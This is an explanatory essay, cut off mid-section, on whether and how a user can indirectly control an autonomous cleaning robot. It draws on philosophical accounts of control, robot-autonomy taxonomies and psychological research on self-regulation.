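# Indirect control over autonomous robots

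## What is indirect control, and why do autonomous robots raise the question?

Indirect control means bringing about an outcome by acting on something that then produces it through its own workings. Direct control means bringing about a movement or change by command or bodily action, with no other decision-maker in between. A driver directly controls a car's direction by turning the steering wheel. A passenger with a chauffeur controls where the car goes indirectly, by telling the chauffeur, who has to hear the request, be willing to follow it and do the steering.

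The same difference exists within one person. Most people can raise an arm simply by deciding to. Nobody can will away a bad mood like that, but people can do something they know usually helps and wait for it to work. *Shaping Our Mental Lives* (Debus 2016) gives the case of Emma, who comes home a little sad and puts on music that she knows will cheer her up. She has a goal for her mood and knows how the music affects her, but she does not control the change step by step.

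An autonomous robot selects its own actions based on what it senses, without a human command for each one. Its user is somewhere between the passenger and Emma. The robot does its own steering, like a chauffeur, but may have no way to take requests. It also responds to what happens around it in fairly regular ways, as a mood does, and a user who knows those regularities could arrange things so that the robot does what the user wants. It is unclear whether such a user controls the robot or merely benefits from what it does anyway.

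Indirect control can be precise. Debus treats directness and precision as separate properties of an action: a direct action engages with the process the person wants to change, and a precise one lets the person determine exactly what results. Turning a steering wheel is both. Shutting the study door before a robot vacuum cleaner starts is indirect, because it acts on the door rather than the robot's motors, but the result for the study is exact, because the robot stays out.

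### What autonomy means in robotics

Roboticists usually treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) sets out levels from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, to full autonomy. It defines an autonomous robot as one that senses its environment, plans based on what it senses, and acts to reach a task-specific goal without external control. Either the robot or a person may set the goal, so a robot can rank as highly autonomous even if a person chose its task, such as cleaning floors.

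Various kinds of supervision lie between the two ends. The interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* contrasts a teleoperated robot, which needs its operator throughout the task, with a delivery robot that takes orders at intervals and works unattended in between. Other arrangements depend on the user's consent. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes two: the robot suggests an activity and starts only once the user agrees, or it announces what it is doing and continues unless the user objects. Asking first keeps the user informed and in charge but requires them to answer many questions. Continuing unless stopped demands less of the user but may give the impression that the robot has taken over.

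A single machine can also offer several levels of control. The system in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* lets people direct robots in a kitchen with an eye tracker and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot with eye movements, selects objects by looking at them and issues each action command through the EEG. At the middle level, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. At the top level, the user conveys only an overall intention, such as the choice of a drink, and the robot does all the moving and handling. Even then the user tells the robot what to do, as the passenger tells the chauffeur, whereas the purest form of indirect control would not require even that instruction.

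### Why one scale is too crude

Placing robot autonomy on a single scale from remote operation to independence suggests that the human loses whatever control the robot gains. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, criticise such models, in which 90% human involvement implies 10% robot involvement. They reviewed 500 papers from four human-robot interaction venues. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those, about three quarters, the word meant the absence of a human operator.

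The ambiguity can make research findings appear to conflict. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which greater robot autonomy led to more trust and another in which it led to less. They suggest that both can be right, because the first appears to have measured how little people intervened and the second how sophisticated the robot's thinking was. They therefore separate six forms of autonomy. The table shows how many papers used each form in a definition (some used more than one) and gives an example of each from robot cleaning.

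| Form of autonomy | What varies | Papers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far human operators stay out of the robot's work while it runs | 178 | The robot cleans an assigned area and nobody intervenes |
| Intentional | How far the robot, while running, pursues a goal that it represents internally | 3 | It heads for uncleaned floor instead of wandering at random |
| Shared | How far human and robot both take a purposeful part while it runs | 49 | A person carries it from room to room and it cleans each room alone |
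| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified before it started | 18 | It works out a route on the spot instead of following a stored list of moves |
| Cognitive | How far it perceives, reasons, learns and decides | 34 | It learns from earlier runs where dirt collects |
| Physical | How far it takes physical action, including how freely it moves and how long its energy lasts | 4 | It roams the whole flat and recharges itself |

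A robot can have much of one form of autonomy and little of the other. A robot that wanders about with no purpose needs no operator, so it has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. A drone swarm typically shows the opposite pattern, in which the machines do much goal-directed work but also need much involvement from the human operator. A scale on which the machines' share and the operator's share must add up to a fixed total cannot represent the swarm.

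Non-deterministic autonomy is the form of autonomy most relevant to whether a user can foresee what a robot will do, but it is also the hardest to measure. Kim and colleagues concede that they do not know how to do so. One could count the "if" statements in the code or the variety of places in which the robot might run, but in each case the programming would still determine what the robot does in a given situation. This helps someone trying to steer the robot, because a robot that works out its own route can still be quite predictable to a person who knows how it chooses.

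Other authors divide autonomy differently. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. A robot vacuum cleaner is highly self-sufficient but has almost no self-directedness. The paper also discusses Castelfranchi's idea that autonomy is a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from another agent with respect to a particular task. A cleaning robot may choose its path across the carpet independently of its owner but depend on the owner to open a closed door. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend and how far the work proceeds without continuous input. It recommends reporting, as a further dimension, who sets the goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and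 remains accountable. A robot could therefore act for hours without help while a person kept authority over its purpose.

Most of these schemes leave out indirect control. Operational autonomy depends on how much a human operator is involved while the robot runs. Someone who moves a chair an hour before the robot starts is hardly operating it and has not specified its behaviour in advance, but may well have changed where it goes. Kim and colleagues note that even operationally autonomous robots usually remain tied to their environment and to human operators. So a high autonomy score does not show how much influence the user has over the result.

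### Robot autonomy and the autonomy of persons

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in moral and political philosophy it refers to people governing themselves. For Kant, an autonomous will freely follows the universal moral law and is not determined by outside authority or the person's own inclinations. In self-determination theory, a psychological account of human motivation, a person's motivation is autonomous when they endorse the action as their own. Kim and colleagues observe that if roboticists adopted Kant's notion, no current robot would count as autonomous.

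Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, make it a rule of method to separate two uses of "autonomy". Applied to a machine, the word describes a technical capacity, while applied to people it is a normative term about how they ought to live and be treated. Confusing the two means inferring what ought to be from what is. To keep to the technical sense, Funk and Coeckelbergh rank tools by how much of an action the human body still supplies. With a hand axe, the body supplies all the energy, movement, aim and monitoring. A weaving machine has its own energy supply and carries out a routine. With embedded technical autonomy, the machine also solves some problems as they arise, within ends that people have set. With technical semi-autonomy, it sets some aims of its own under human monitoring. Their example is a social robot that registers how often its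 user forgets the door key and starts memory games with the user. The last level is total autonomy, which they regarded in 2020 as science fiction.

Calling a robot autonomous means only that nobody commands each of its movements, so someone may still control it by other means. A person who is autonomous in the moral sense makes choices that other people do not govern. Confusing the two senses makes the question of control look too easy, because it would seem to follow that nobody controls an autonomous robot. The difference also matters morally. A user who shuts a door in front of a robot vacuum cleaner does not override a will, as someone might by secretly arranging a flatmate's surroundings to keep the flatmate at home. Robots built to look human may raise a further worry about the value of controlling them that a robot vacuum cleaner does not.

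### Policy, intervention and feedback

A robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in response to what it senses. Engineers may write the rule themselves or have the robot learn it. A very simple policy for cleaning would be to drive straight ahead until the bumper touches something, back off, turn by a random angle and drive on. A more elaborate one would build a map and head for the nearest area not yet cleaned. For many purposes, the user does not need to have read the program and only needs to know the resulting pattern of behavior, for instance that the robot always starts with the hall and gets stuck on the fringe of the rug. If the robot turns at random, the user cannot predict its path but can still expect it to cover most of an open room, given enough time.

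An intervention is anything a user does to the robot, its settings or its surroundings in order to change what it does. Debus sets a stricter test, under which an intervention must bring about a change that would not otherwise have occurred. Shutting the door of a room that the robot was going to skip anyway fails this test, whatever the user intended. Debus gives the example of a policewoman who regulates traffic. She drives none of the cars, but she must be able to make a difference to the flow of traffic in order to guide it towards a goal.

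Feedback is information about the result so far, used to correct the next step. Emma notices whether the music is helping and changes the record if it is not. The user of a cleaning robot can look at the floor, or at a map of the last run if the robot provides one. A user without feedback can still prepare a run from past experience, but will not find out when the robot has started to behave differently. Philosophers count this monitoring as one of several dimensions of control, alongside understanding and the ability to stop what is being controlled.

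### A household robot

A robot might clean a flat on its own schedule. Its user can close doors, move objects, place markers on the floor that the robot will not cross, and change general settings, such as its starting time or how thoroughly it cleans each patch. The user has no joystick, has no button that sends the robot to the kitchen, and never picks it up. This differs from carrying a vacuum cleaner from room to room, which Kim and colleagues count as control exchanged between human and robot, with the human in charge of the moves between rooms.

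Suppose the robot starts at four in the afternoon, works outwards from its charging station and runs low on battery before it has covered the whole flat. The kitchen is the furthest room, so it often stays dirty. The user has guests coming at six, so before leaving for work they close the bedroom and study doors and put the kitchen chairs on the table. At four the robot finds the two nearer rooms shut and reaches the kitchen with plenty of charge. The user comes home to a clean kitchen floor, except for a strip where a shopping bag was standing, and makes a note to hang the bag up next time.

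The user relied on knowledge of the robot's policy, intervened before the run and got feedback after it. The robot selected every movement itself. Some of the user's options come close to commands. A marker works only because the robot's policy includes a response to markers, so one might call it an instruction written on the floor, whereas a closed door stops any robot that cannot open it. The user also dictates the start time. But neither a marker nor a start time specifies which way the robot should turn, and the user has to work out from the robot's habits how either will affect the state of the kitchen.

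The kitchen would not have been cleaned without the user's actions, but that may not be enough to show that the user controlled where the robot cleaned. A neighbour with the same robot and floor plan might close the same two doors to save on heating and clear the chairs to look for a lost earring. The neighbour's robot would then take the same path and leave the kitchen just as clean. Both people would have made the difference that Debus's test requires, but only the user was trying to get the kitchen cleaned and knew how to do it.

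## What counts as control, and can a self-directing machine be under it?

The neighbour changed where the robot went without trying to. The philosopher Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, describes a similar case in which someone waves to a friend and accidentally knocks the steering wheel with an arm. The person causes the wheel to turn but does not control it, because they were not aiming to turn it. Kelley therefore makes having an aim one of the conditions for controlling a movement, whether one's own or someone else's. To aim at something, in this sense, is to represent it as something to bring about.

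Having an aim is not enough for control, since the user might want a clean kitchen and get one by luck. Accounts of control differ mainly over what must connect the aim to the result.

### Control by feedback

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the desired range, switches on the air conditioning when the room gets too warm, and then measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop, because information about the result returns to the device that produced it. An ordinary toaster is an open loop, because it runs until its timer stops, regardless of how dark the bread is. Gentry points out in *Extended Control Systems* that a toaster that checked how dark the bread was getting would be more flexible and make fewer mistakes.

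The cleaning robot has closed loops of its own if it uses its sensors to correct its path along a wall. Whether the user also closes a loop depends on the period considered. On a single afternoon the user resembles the toaster, because they have shut the doors and gone to work and can correct nothing until the evening. Over several weeks they do close a loop, because what they find each evening guides how they prepare the next run. One correction a day is enough to deal with dirt that builds up slowly, but not to keep the robot away from a wine glass that somebody has just put on the floor.

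Feedback improves control but is not always necessary for it. Kelley contrasts a leopard, which adjusts its movements throughout a hunt, with a frog, which cannot adjust its tongue after shooting it at a fly. The frog still controls its tongue. Similarly, a user who prepared the flat well but never inspected the floor could have controlled that day's cleaning.

Gentry starts from Daniel Dennett's definition of control, which emphasizes power over the result. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The "wanting" need not be human, so a thermostat qualifies. The household user can get the robot to clean the kitchen or skip the study but cannot make it cross the hall in a spiral, even if it sometimes moves in spirals. The user's control therefore looks nearly complete if the robot's states are defined by the rooms it cleans, but very slight if they are defined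 by the paths it takes.

### Repeatable success

*The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) shows that a person's intention can cause exactly the intended result without the person having controlled it. In its example, Frankie, a terrible baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings intending to hit a home run, and hits one. He could not do it again, least of all if the ball came in slightly faster or an inch higher. Having control means being able to carry out an intention repeatedly and in varied circumstances.

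Shepherd measures a person's control with respect to an intention by their rate of success across a large, well-chosen set of circumstances in which they have the intention and try to carry it out. The rate depends on how closely the result must match the intention. If Bill aims at the bullseye 100 times, hits it 11 times, lands within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, his control is 0.11 at the strictest level, 0.46 at the next and 0.82 at the loosest.

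The household user's control could be measured in the same way. Suppose they try to get the kitchen floor clean on 100 afternoons. It ends up spotless on 60 of them, and on 85 the robot misses at most a strip or a corner. Their control is then 0.6 or 0.85, depending on how clean they want the floor. But if the battery was new and the floor clear on all 100 afternoons, neither figure shows how the user would manage with an old battery or a cluttered floor. Shepherd doubts that everyday talk about how much control someone has refers to anything precise until we specify the circumstances.

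Success can be repeatable in different ways. Kelley compares two basketball players. One can make a free throw when she is tired, when it is cold, indoors or outdoors. The other succeeds only in very particular conditions, but can then choose whether the ball drops straight in or goes in off the backboard. Both control their throws. Similarly, one user of a household robot might get the kitchen cleaned whatever the state of the flat but have no method for any other room. Another might be able to send the robot to any room, but only if the battery is full and nothing is lying about.

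Whether a person who has control exercised it on a given occasion also depends on how the result came about. In Gentry's restatement of Shepherd's conditions, the behaviour has to come close to the goal, lie within the person's normal range, and arise in the way that normally produces their successes. The last condition excludes a bad basketball shot that a gust of wind carries into the basket. It would also exclude a case where the user's plan gets the robot into the kitchen only by accident, because the user shuts the study door with a bang that wakes a flatmate, who then carries the robot there.

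Debus requires that an intervention make a difference, and Shepherd has a similar requirement, counting a case as a success only if the intention helps bring about the outcome. If the robot would have reached the kitchen on all 100 afternoons with every door open, the credit for the user's perfect record belongs to the robot.

### Guidance without alternatives

Dennett's definition requires that the controller could have brought about something else. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built on this by distinguishing guidance control from regulative control. People have guidance control, which matters mainly for responsibility, when their behaviour comes from their own mechanism for responding to reasons. Regulative control also includes the power to make things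 go differently.

Suppose the user's flatmate is at home and wants the kitchen clean just as much. If the user had left the bedroom and study doors open, the flatmate would have shut them. But the user shuts them, so the flatmate does nothing. The user's preparations got the robot into the kitchen, even though it would have ended up there whatever the user did.

Kelley discusses a case with the same structure, in which someone raises an arm while an onlooker stands ready to interfere if anything changes. The answer is to ask what would happen without the onlooker. If the flatmate were out, the user could shut the kitchen and get the study cleaned instead. The user still has that ability when the flatmate is there, but can't use it. If no preparation by the user could have produced a different result, with or without the flatmate, it would be hard to see what the preparations contributed.

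Guidance control applies easily to the user's own conduct, because the user has reasons to shut the doors and does so. It applies less well to the robot's movements, because the robot's mechanism produces them, not the user's.

### Five dimensions of control

Philosophers of technology also divide control into dimensions, and a person may have a lot of one and little of another. One list of five covers whether the thing matches the person's wishes or instructions, how well the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how often and how precisely they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. Someone who fully had all five in every circumstance would have as much control as possible.

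The household user meets some conditions for control better than others. On the day of the dinner, the robot cleans what they wanted, except the strip by the shopping bag. But if the guests cancel at noon and the user would now prefer a clean study, the robot will still go to the kitchen. The user understands the robot's habits but not its program. They can check the result in the evening but can't monitor the run. They can intervene only before the robot sets off, and only crudely, because closing a door shuts off roughly one whole room. They can change tomorrow's starting time but can't stop today's run from the office.

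Other people may have what the user lacks. The manufacturer understands the program and may be able to alter it, and a flatmate who stays at home can watch the run and open a door. Control can be divided in this way among several people so that none of them has much.

How much understanding control requires is disputed. Dennett observes that the pilot of a remote-controlled plane first has to discover what the plane can do and which joystick movements make it do those things. Gentry agrees that a pilot must know how to make the plane roll, but not how the plane's mechanism produces the roll. The pilot also doesn't have to know that the roll will succeed; a reasonable expectation is enough. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, likewise argue against explaining control by knowledge. A user who wrongly believed that the robot went to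 the kitchen because it could smell food would still get good results by shutting the other doors, but would fail if they tried to lure it into the study with food.

### Prediction, luck, influence and reliance

Control requires that a person's aim help explain their reliable success. A user who knows that the robot always starts with the hall can predict at breakfast that the hall will be clean by half past four, but wanting it clean does not turn the prediction into control. Kelley makes the point with digestion. Your stomach works reliably, so if you feel it gurgle and form the aim of digesting, you will get what you aimed at, and not by luck. You still have not controlled your digestion, because your aim does not help explain why it happens.

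Luck is different, because a lucky person's intention may well explain the result, as Frankie's did, but would rarely produce it again. Influence is weaker still. Someone who stamps on the floor near a robot that reacts to vibrations may make it swerve every time, but they don't control where it goes unless they can use the swerves to guide the robot where they want.

Reliance is the hardest to tell apart from control, because a person can build a plan around a robot in either case. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone distinguish three ways one agent can delegate part of a task to another: exploiting what the other will do anyway, inducing it to do something, and reaching an agreement with it. A user who decides to receive the guests in the hall because the robot always cleans it first is exploiting the robot's routine, and has changed their own plans but not the robot's behaviour. A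 user who shuts the bedroom and study doors induces the robot to go to the kitchen. Agreement is impossible with a robot that responds only to doors and floor markers, because it cannot receive a request and accept it.

Indirect control without instructions therefore requires inducement, though reliance can come close to it. A user might consider every morning whether the robot's usual round will suit them and shut doors only when it will not. On days when they leave the doors open, they are relying on the routine, but they have checked that it serves their purpose and would have changed it otherwise.

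Inducement has a further condition. When a person's success is explained mostly by something outside them, they control the result only if they use that outside mechanism as a means and their intention to use it helps bring about the result. Kelley illustrates this with a medical examination. You intend to kick your leg. Unknown to you, the doctor can read minds, wants to fulfil your intention and taps your knee with a hammer. Your intention helps explain the kick, and the doctor is skilful enough to have produced it in many other circumstances, yet only the doctor controls it. If you had known about the doctor and had intended to kick by way of the tap, you would both have controlled the kick.

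In a household version of the case, the user complains about the kitchen floor over breakfast, and the flatmate overhears and shuts the two doors. If the user was only complaining, the flatmate controlled where the robot went, but if the complaint was meant as a hint, the user shared that control. A user who shuts the doors themselves, so that the robot's battery will last until it reaches the kitchen, is plainly using the way the robot works as a means of getting it there.

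### The objection from self-control

A steering wheel has no say in where the car goes. The robot selects its own movements, and this suggests an argument that no amount of skill with doors could answer:

1. If something controls itself, nothing else controls it.
2. An autonomous robot controls itself.
3. So its user does not control it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the user controls the robot has to reject or qualify one of them. Wheeler's *Autonomy* gives some support to both premises. Wheeler takes a machine's autonomy to be its control over itself or over some part of its activity. As a first approximation, something lacks autonomy if outside forces control its behaviour. If that were a complete account, "self-controlled" would simply mean "not controlled from outside", and the first premise would be true by definition.

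One reply is that the robot controls itself only to some extent. Wheeler takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden three ways in which a system's control over itself can vary in degree. First, its responses may depend on its past experience rather than on a program fixed from the start. Second, its behaviour may come from the interaction of its parts, with no central plan, as in a well-known computer simulation in which virtual birds form a flock by following three simple rules about distance and speed. Third, it may be able to reflect on the mechanisms that direct its behaviour and change them.

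A cleaning robot that drives until it bumps into something and then turns at random scores close to zero on all three. It learns nothing and cannot revise its rule. Its coverage of the floor results from that one simple rule and the position of the furniture, not from a plan in its program. Kelley finds it similarly unclear whether heating and ventilation systems have aims and, if they do, whether those aims belong to the system or to its builder. If the robot's only aims are its designer's, it is odd to say that it controls itself and keeps everyone else from controlling it.

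This reply works only for simple machines. A robot that used earlier runs to learn where dirt collects would score higher on experience, and one that could revise how it cleans would score higher on reflection. Each improvement would make the objection somewhat stronger again. A user's control would then depend on the robot being too simple to count as self-controlled, although a cleverer robot might be easier to steer if it responded more consistently.

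Wheeler also gives a reason to reject the opening premise. One can control something without controlling every force that acts on it. A skilled footballer cannot control the wind but can allow for it or even use it, and a free kick that curls in on the wind is still under the player's control. Outside causes can therefore shape behaviour without taking over control of it. Following Dennett, Wheeler further holds that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing without destroying its autonomy, by controlling the outside factors that cause it, through its own mechanisms, to act in predictable ways.

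Shutting doors fits this description. In a more extreme case, the user could line the flat with boards so that the robot had only one route, from the charging station to the kitchen. The user would then determine nearly every metre of the journey, but the robot's sensors, motors and program would work as they did before. It therefore seems better to say that the robot still steers itself and that the user has settled where this will take it. Anyone who accepts the opening premise has to say instead that the robot has stopped controlling itself.

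Wheeler mentions the possibility of indirect control as one of several subtleties and leaves others to work out the details. Such control also depends on the self-controlled thing reacting predictably. The objection no longer applies to all autonomous robots, but it could still apply to one whose reactions the user cannot foresee.

### One controls the goal, the other the movements

One natural way to count both as controllers is to say that the user controls which room gets cleaned and the robot controls how it moves. Kelley's theory allows for this, because on it an agent controls a movement only under some description. When you use the doctor as a means to kick, you control the movement as a kick, while perhaps only the doctor controls it as a very forceful kick. Someone who eats in order to digest may control the fact that they digest, but not the individual contractions of their stomach.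 Kelley compares this with a lightning strike that explains why a house burned down but not how each part burned. Similarly, the closed doors explain why the robot reached the kitchen but not why it turned left at the table leg.

The user's job and the robot's are easy to separate when the robot bumps and turns at random. Such a robot represents no goal, so only the user is aiming at a clean kitchen. But when a robot that builds a map and heads for the nearest uncleaned floor enters the kitchen, it and the user have the same target, the kitchen floor. Their jobs now overlap, and a defender of the objection could narrow the premise, claiming only that if a thing controls itself in some respect, nothing else controls it in that respect.

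The narrower premise looks false too. Kelley denies that a person has to be the only controller of what they do, even under a single description. The host of a pot-luck dinner controls it, although the guests partly control it by bringing the food. Postal workers partly control the delivery of a letter that the sender controls by posting it. The guests and postal workers have agreed to help, and a cleaning robot has not. But agreement seems to affect how reliable the help is, not whether control can be shared, and a robot that goes to the kitchen whenever the nearer rooms are shut is at least as reliable as most dinner guests.

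The objection still holds for the details of the robot's movement. Controlling which room the robot cleans doesn't let the user control whether it scratches a table leg there, because the scratch depends on a turn that the robot selects. The user can prevent the scratch by putting the table out of reach or wrapping the leg in felt, but this doesn't give them control over how the robot turns.

Controlling the cleaning also doesn't make it the user's action. According to Kelley, a person's actions are changes in that person's own body or mind. Someone who trains their dog may have a good deal of control over its barking, but the dog still does the barking. Likewise, the user's action was shutting two doors, and the robot did the cleaning.

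### User and robot as one system

Another reply avoids the conflict by denying that user and robot are separate controllers. Gentry develops it with the example of a photographer using an autofocus camera. A sensor in the camera compares two images of the subject, measures how far out of alignment they are and sends a correction to the lens, repeatedly and in a fraction of a second. The camera is therefore a controller itself, but Gentry argues that it and the photographer can together form a single "extended control system" that takes focused pictures.

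Three features help to bind the person and the device together. First, the device processes information about what it is controlling and maintains that control without help. Second, the person has a reasonable expectation of what the device will do. Someone who expects the camera to shoot fire is not extending their control into it. Third, the person delegates part of the task to the device. Gentry defines delegation more narrowly than Castelfranchi and Falcone do. On Gentry's definition, the person engages the device in a way that makes its contribution depend on them, and the device takes over a goal that their own goal entails. For example, wanting clear photographs entails wanting the subject in focus, and the camera takes over the focusing.

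If the household user and the robot formed a system of this kind, there would be no "something else" to control the robot, so the premise that nothing else controls a self-controlled thing would no longer matter. The robot has sensors and corrects its own path, and the user's expectations are reasonable. Delegation is more doubtful. By setting a starting time, the user makes the robot's work depend on them and hands over the task of cleaning, but not of cleaning the kitchen in particular, because a closed study door carries no information about what the user wants from the kitchen. User and robot might therefore form one system for cleaning floors but remain separate in the choice of room. Gentry does not present the three features as strictly necessary, so this counts against the merger without ruling it out.

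Gentry also considers a general objection to the idea that two things can merge into one system, taken from the debate about whether minds extend into notebooks and phones. Two things can affect each other constantly without being parts of one thing, so the photographer and the camera might be two separate controllers that interact. Gentry replies by comparing them to a corporation. When a company buys a competitor, the people who carry out the purchase are together doing just what the company is doing. In the right circumstances they make up the company, although the same people could have existed without it. Likewise, the photographer and the camera together do what the system does.

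Even if the analogy holds, it does not answer the objection that the user lacks control over the robot. The user and robot could together control the cleaning without the user controlling the robot, just as a company can control its own affairs while its staff ignore the chairman.

Gentry's description of the camera, before merging comes up, is more useful here. The photographer controls the autofocus by engaging it, and the autofocus controls the lens. The autofocus corrects itself without the photographer's help, but nobody would say the photographer has lost control of the focus. If one controller can work through another like this, the opening premise is false, and user and robot can remain separate. But the camera is an easy case, because the photographer chooses the subject by pointing the camera at it and can see in the viewfinder whether it is sharp before taking the picture. The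 household user has to convey the choice of room by arranging doors and does not see the kitchen until they come home.

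## Is guiding a robot like regulating oneself?

People often have to manage themselves indirectly, as the household user manages the robot. Someone who can't stop wanting a cigarette can leave the cigarettes at home and let the craving pass. In psychology, self-regulation means bringing one's own behaviour, moods and habits into line with one's goals. Emma puts on music to cheer herself up. If she has some control over her mood, a user who shuts two doors might have control over a robot for the same reason. Whether this follows depends on how self-regulation works and how much of it applies to a machine.

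### Managing what one cannot will

*The skill of self-control* (Bermúdez, 2021) uses a story to show that people do more than resist a temptation or give in to it. They pick a method, notice whether it is working and try another if it isn't. In the story, Tom and his husband Tim are saving for a house. While shopping for groceries, Tom notices a rare Burgundy on sale and starts to want it. He pictures himself opening the door of the new home, but the wine still attracts him more. He turns away to read his shopping list, but now he is facing more wine. Finally he phones Tim, who tells him sternly that they have enough wine, and Tom gets on with the shopping.

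The choice of method can matter a great deal. Bermúdez describes Walter Mischel's experiments with four- and five-year-olds, who could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait, usually for 10 to 15 minutes, and get two. Children who followed an instruction to think about how sweet and chewy the marshmallow was waited less than five minutes on average. Those who thought of it as a fluffy cloud waited about 13 minutes, and those who imagined it was only a picture waited about 17. The children could weaken their appetite by changing what they thought about, even though they couldn't switch it off.

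All these methods deal with a temptation that has already begun, but people can also prevent temptations they foresee. Tom could avoid the wine aisle next time, or promise Tim before leaving home that he won't buy wine. The classic example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens although their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. He needs no willpower during the song because he has already made it impossible to give in.

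People with good self-control seem to rely mostly on prevention. Bermúdez cites studies in which the people who reached their long-term goals were those who felt tempted less often, not those who were better at resisting. On this account, struggling with temptations teaches people which situations to avoid, so they gradually stop needing the skill of resisting.

The household user relies almost entirely on prevention. Shutting the study door is like staying out of the wine aisle, but once the robot has started, the user can't do anything like Tom's phone call. Bermúdez compares self-control that people could start but not guide to riding in a self-driving car. The passenger chooses the destination and presses a button, but doesn't control the car's speed, braking or behavior around pedestrians. The user has similarly little control while the robot is cleaning.

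The comparison with self-regulation therefore helps the user only if preparation alone can count as control. Ulysses's case suggests that it can, because his own plan gets him past the Sirens even though he can do nothing once the ropes are tight. But he also relies on a crew who have understood his orders and agreed to carry them out, and the household user has no equivalent of that crew, only something like the ropes.

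### If-then plans

A person can also make an action more likely without removing the alternatives. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, links a situation to a response: "If I feel hungry in the office, then I will go out and buy a salad." The person decides on the response in advance and, as Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe it, delegates the start of the action to a cue.

Such plans seem to work through two processes, according to *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026). People notice the cue more readily, and the cue and the response become so closely linked in memory that the response follows quickly, without a further decision. The response also becomes harder to control at that moment. People who use an if-then plan therefore give up some direct control over an action to make it more likely that they will do what they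 intended.

The benefits of if-then plans are usually modest. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (April 2026), Melum and Martiny-Huenger pooled 12 comparisons from ten articles, covering 2,399 adults. The control groups were also encouraged to eat more fruit and vegetables, but had no help forming if-then plans. People with such plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day than the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48), or about 23 grams at the usual 80 grams a portion. All the studies relied on what people said they had eaten.

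Breitwieser and Reinelt's meta-analysis, published a month earlier, covered a wider range of goals in children under 13. It combined 52 effect sizes from 42 studies with 12,957 participants. Children with if-then plans did 0.31 standard deviations better than those without. The results varied considerably between studies, and the effect was larger in studies with younger children, perhaps because younger children are less able to regulate themselves without a plan.

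Earlier estimates were higher. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies that found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Melum and Martiny-Huenger discuss a larger analysis of 642 comparisons, in which the 373 with a clear if-then format showed an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They caution that this subgroup leans towards laboratory studies in which researchers supplied the plan, whereas people trying to change their diet usually have to write their own.

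These figures measure how much plans change a group's average result, but Shepherd's measure of control depends on how often a particular person succeeds. Still, the figures suggest that indirect control over oneself is often weaker than indirect control over a simple robot. A person who plans to buy a salad may still buy chips, but a robot that can't open doors will stay out of the study whenever the door is shut.

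Floor markers resemble if-then plans more closely than doors do, because the markers rely on a rule in the robot's program. But a person who makes an if-then plan creates the rule and waits for the cue, whereas a household user supplies the cue for a rule that engineers have already programmed.

### A feedback loop within the person

Plans and precautions need correction when they fail. In 1981, the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier described self-regulation as a feedback process similar to a thermostat's. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) divides this process into four parts. People monitor how things are, keep track of how they want them to be, compare the two, and act to reduce any difference. Someone who wants to sleep better might notice that they wake up tired, compare this with how they would like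 to feel, go to bed earlier, and see whether it helps.

People have many such loops, and Muraven arranges them in a hierarchy. A person who needs company may adopt the goal of making a friend, and then the more concrete goal of texting someone they have met. They monitor progress at every level, and if the text gets no answer, they are more likely to try someone else than to stop wanting company.

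On this theory, people feel good when they are approaching a goal fast enough and bad when they are not, and these emotions lead them to change their effort or priorities. Because results may arrive long after the behaviour that caused them, Muraven thinks an agent needs some way to reward itself for small steps, so that it does not abandon a goal while waiting.

The household user's evening checks and next-day preparations form a loop of the same kind, above the robot's own faster loops. The user and robot together can therefore look like a person whose lower goals serve higher ones.

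But the higher loop affects the lower one differently in the two cases. When a person decides to make a friend, this decision gives them the goal of texting someone. When the user decides to have the kitchen cleaned and shuts the study door, the robot doesn't acquire the goal of cleaning the kitchen. The user is more like someone who can't reach a thermostat's dial and opens a window to make the heating come on. The thermostat's target stays the same, but the temperature it measures changes. Changing a general setting, such as how thoroughly the robot cleans each patch, is closer to turning the dial.

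A person also has several goals that limit one another. Muraven considers these conflicts useful because they keep people from pursuing a single goal endlessly. Someone who likes a tidy flat will usually stop vacuuming when a guest falls asleep on the sofa. A robot with no goal besides cleaning will carry on, so the user has to change its schedule to let the guest sleep.

### Making up one's mind and managing it

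Feedback can explain how people steer themselves towards a goal, but it leaves out a form of control they have over their own beliefs and intentions. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi distinguishes two ways of controlling an attitude. One, which she calls evaluative control, is to answer a question. A user who asks whether the robot's battery is failing and concludes from the evidence that it is doesn't need to do anything more to believe it. Similarly, a user who considers whether to buy a new battery and decides that question in favour of buying thereby intends to buy one.

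The other way is managerial control, in which people decide how they would like an attitude to be and then act to make it that way, as they might rearrange furniture. Someone who wants to worry less about the battery might go for a walk or ask a friend to distract them.

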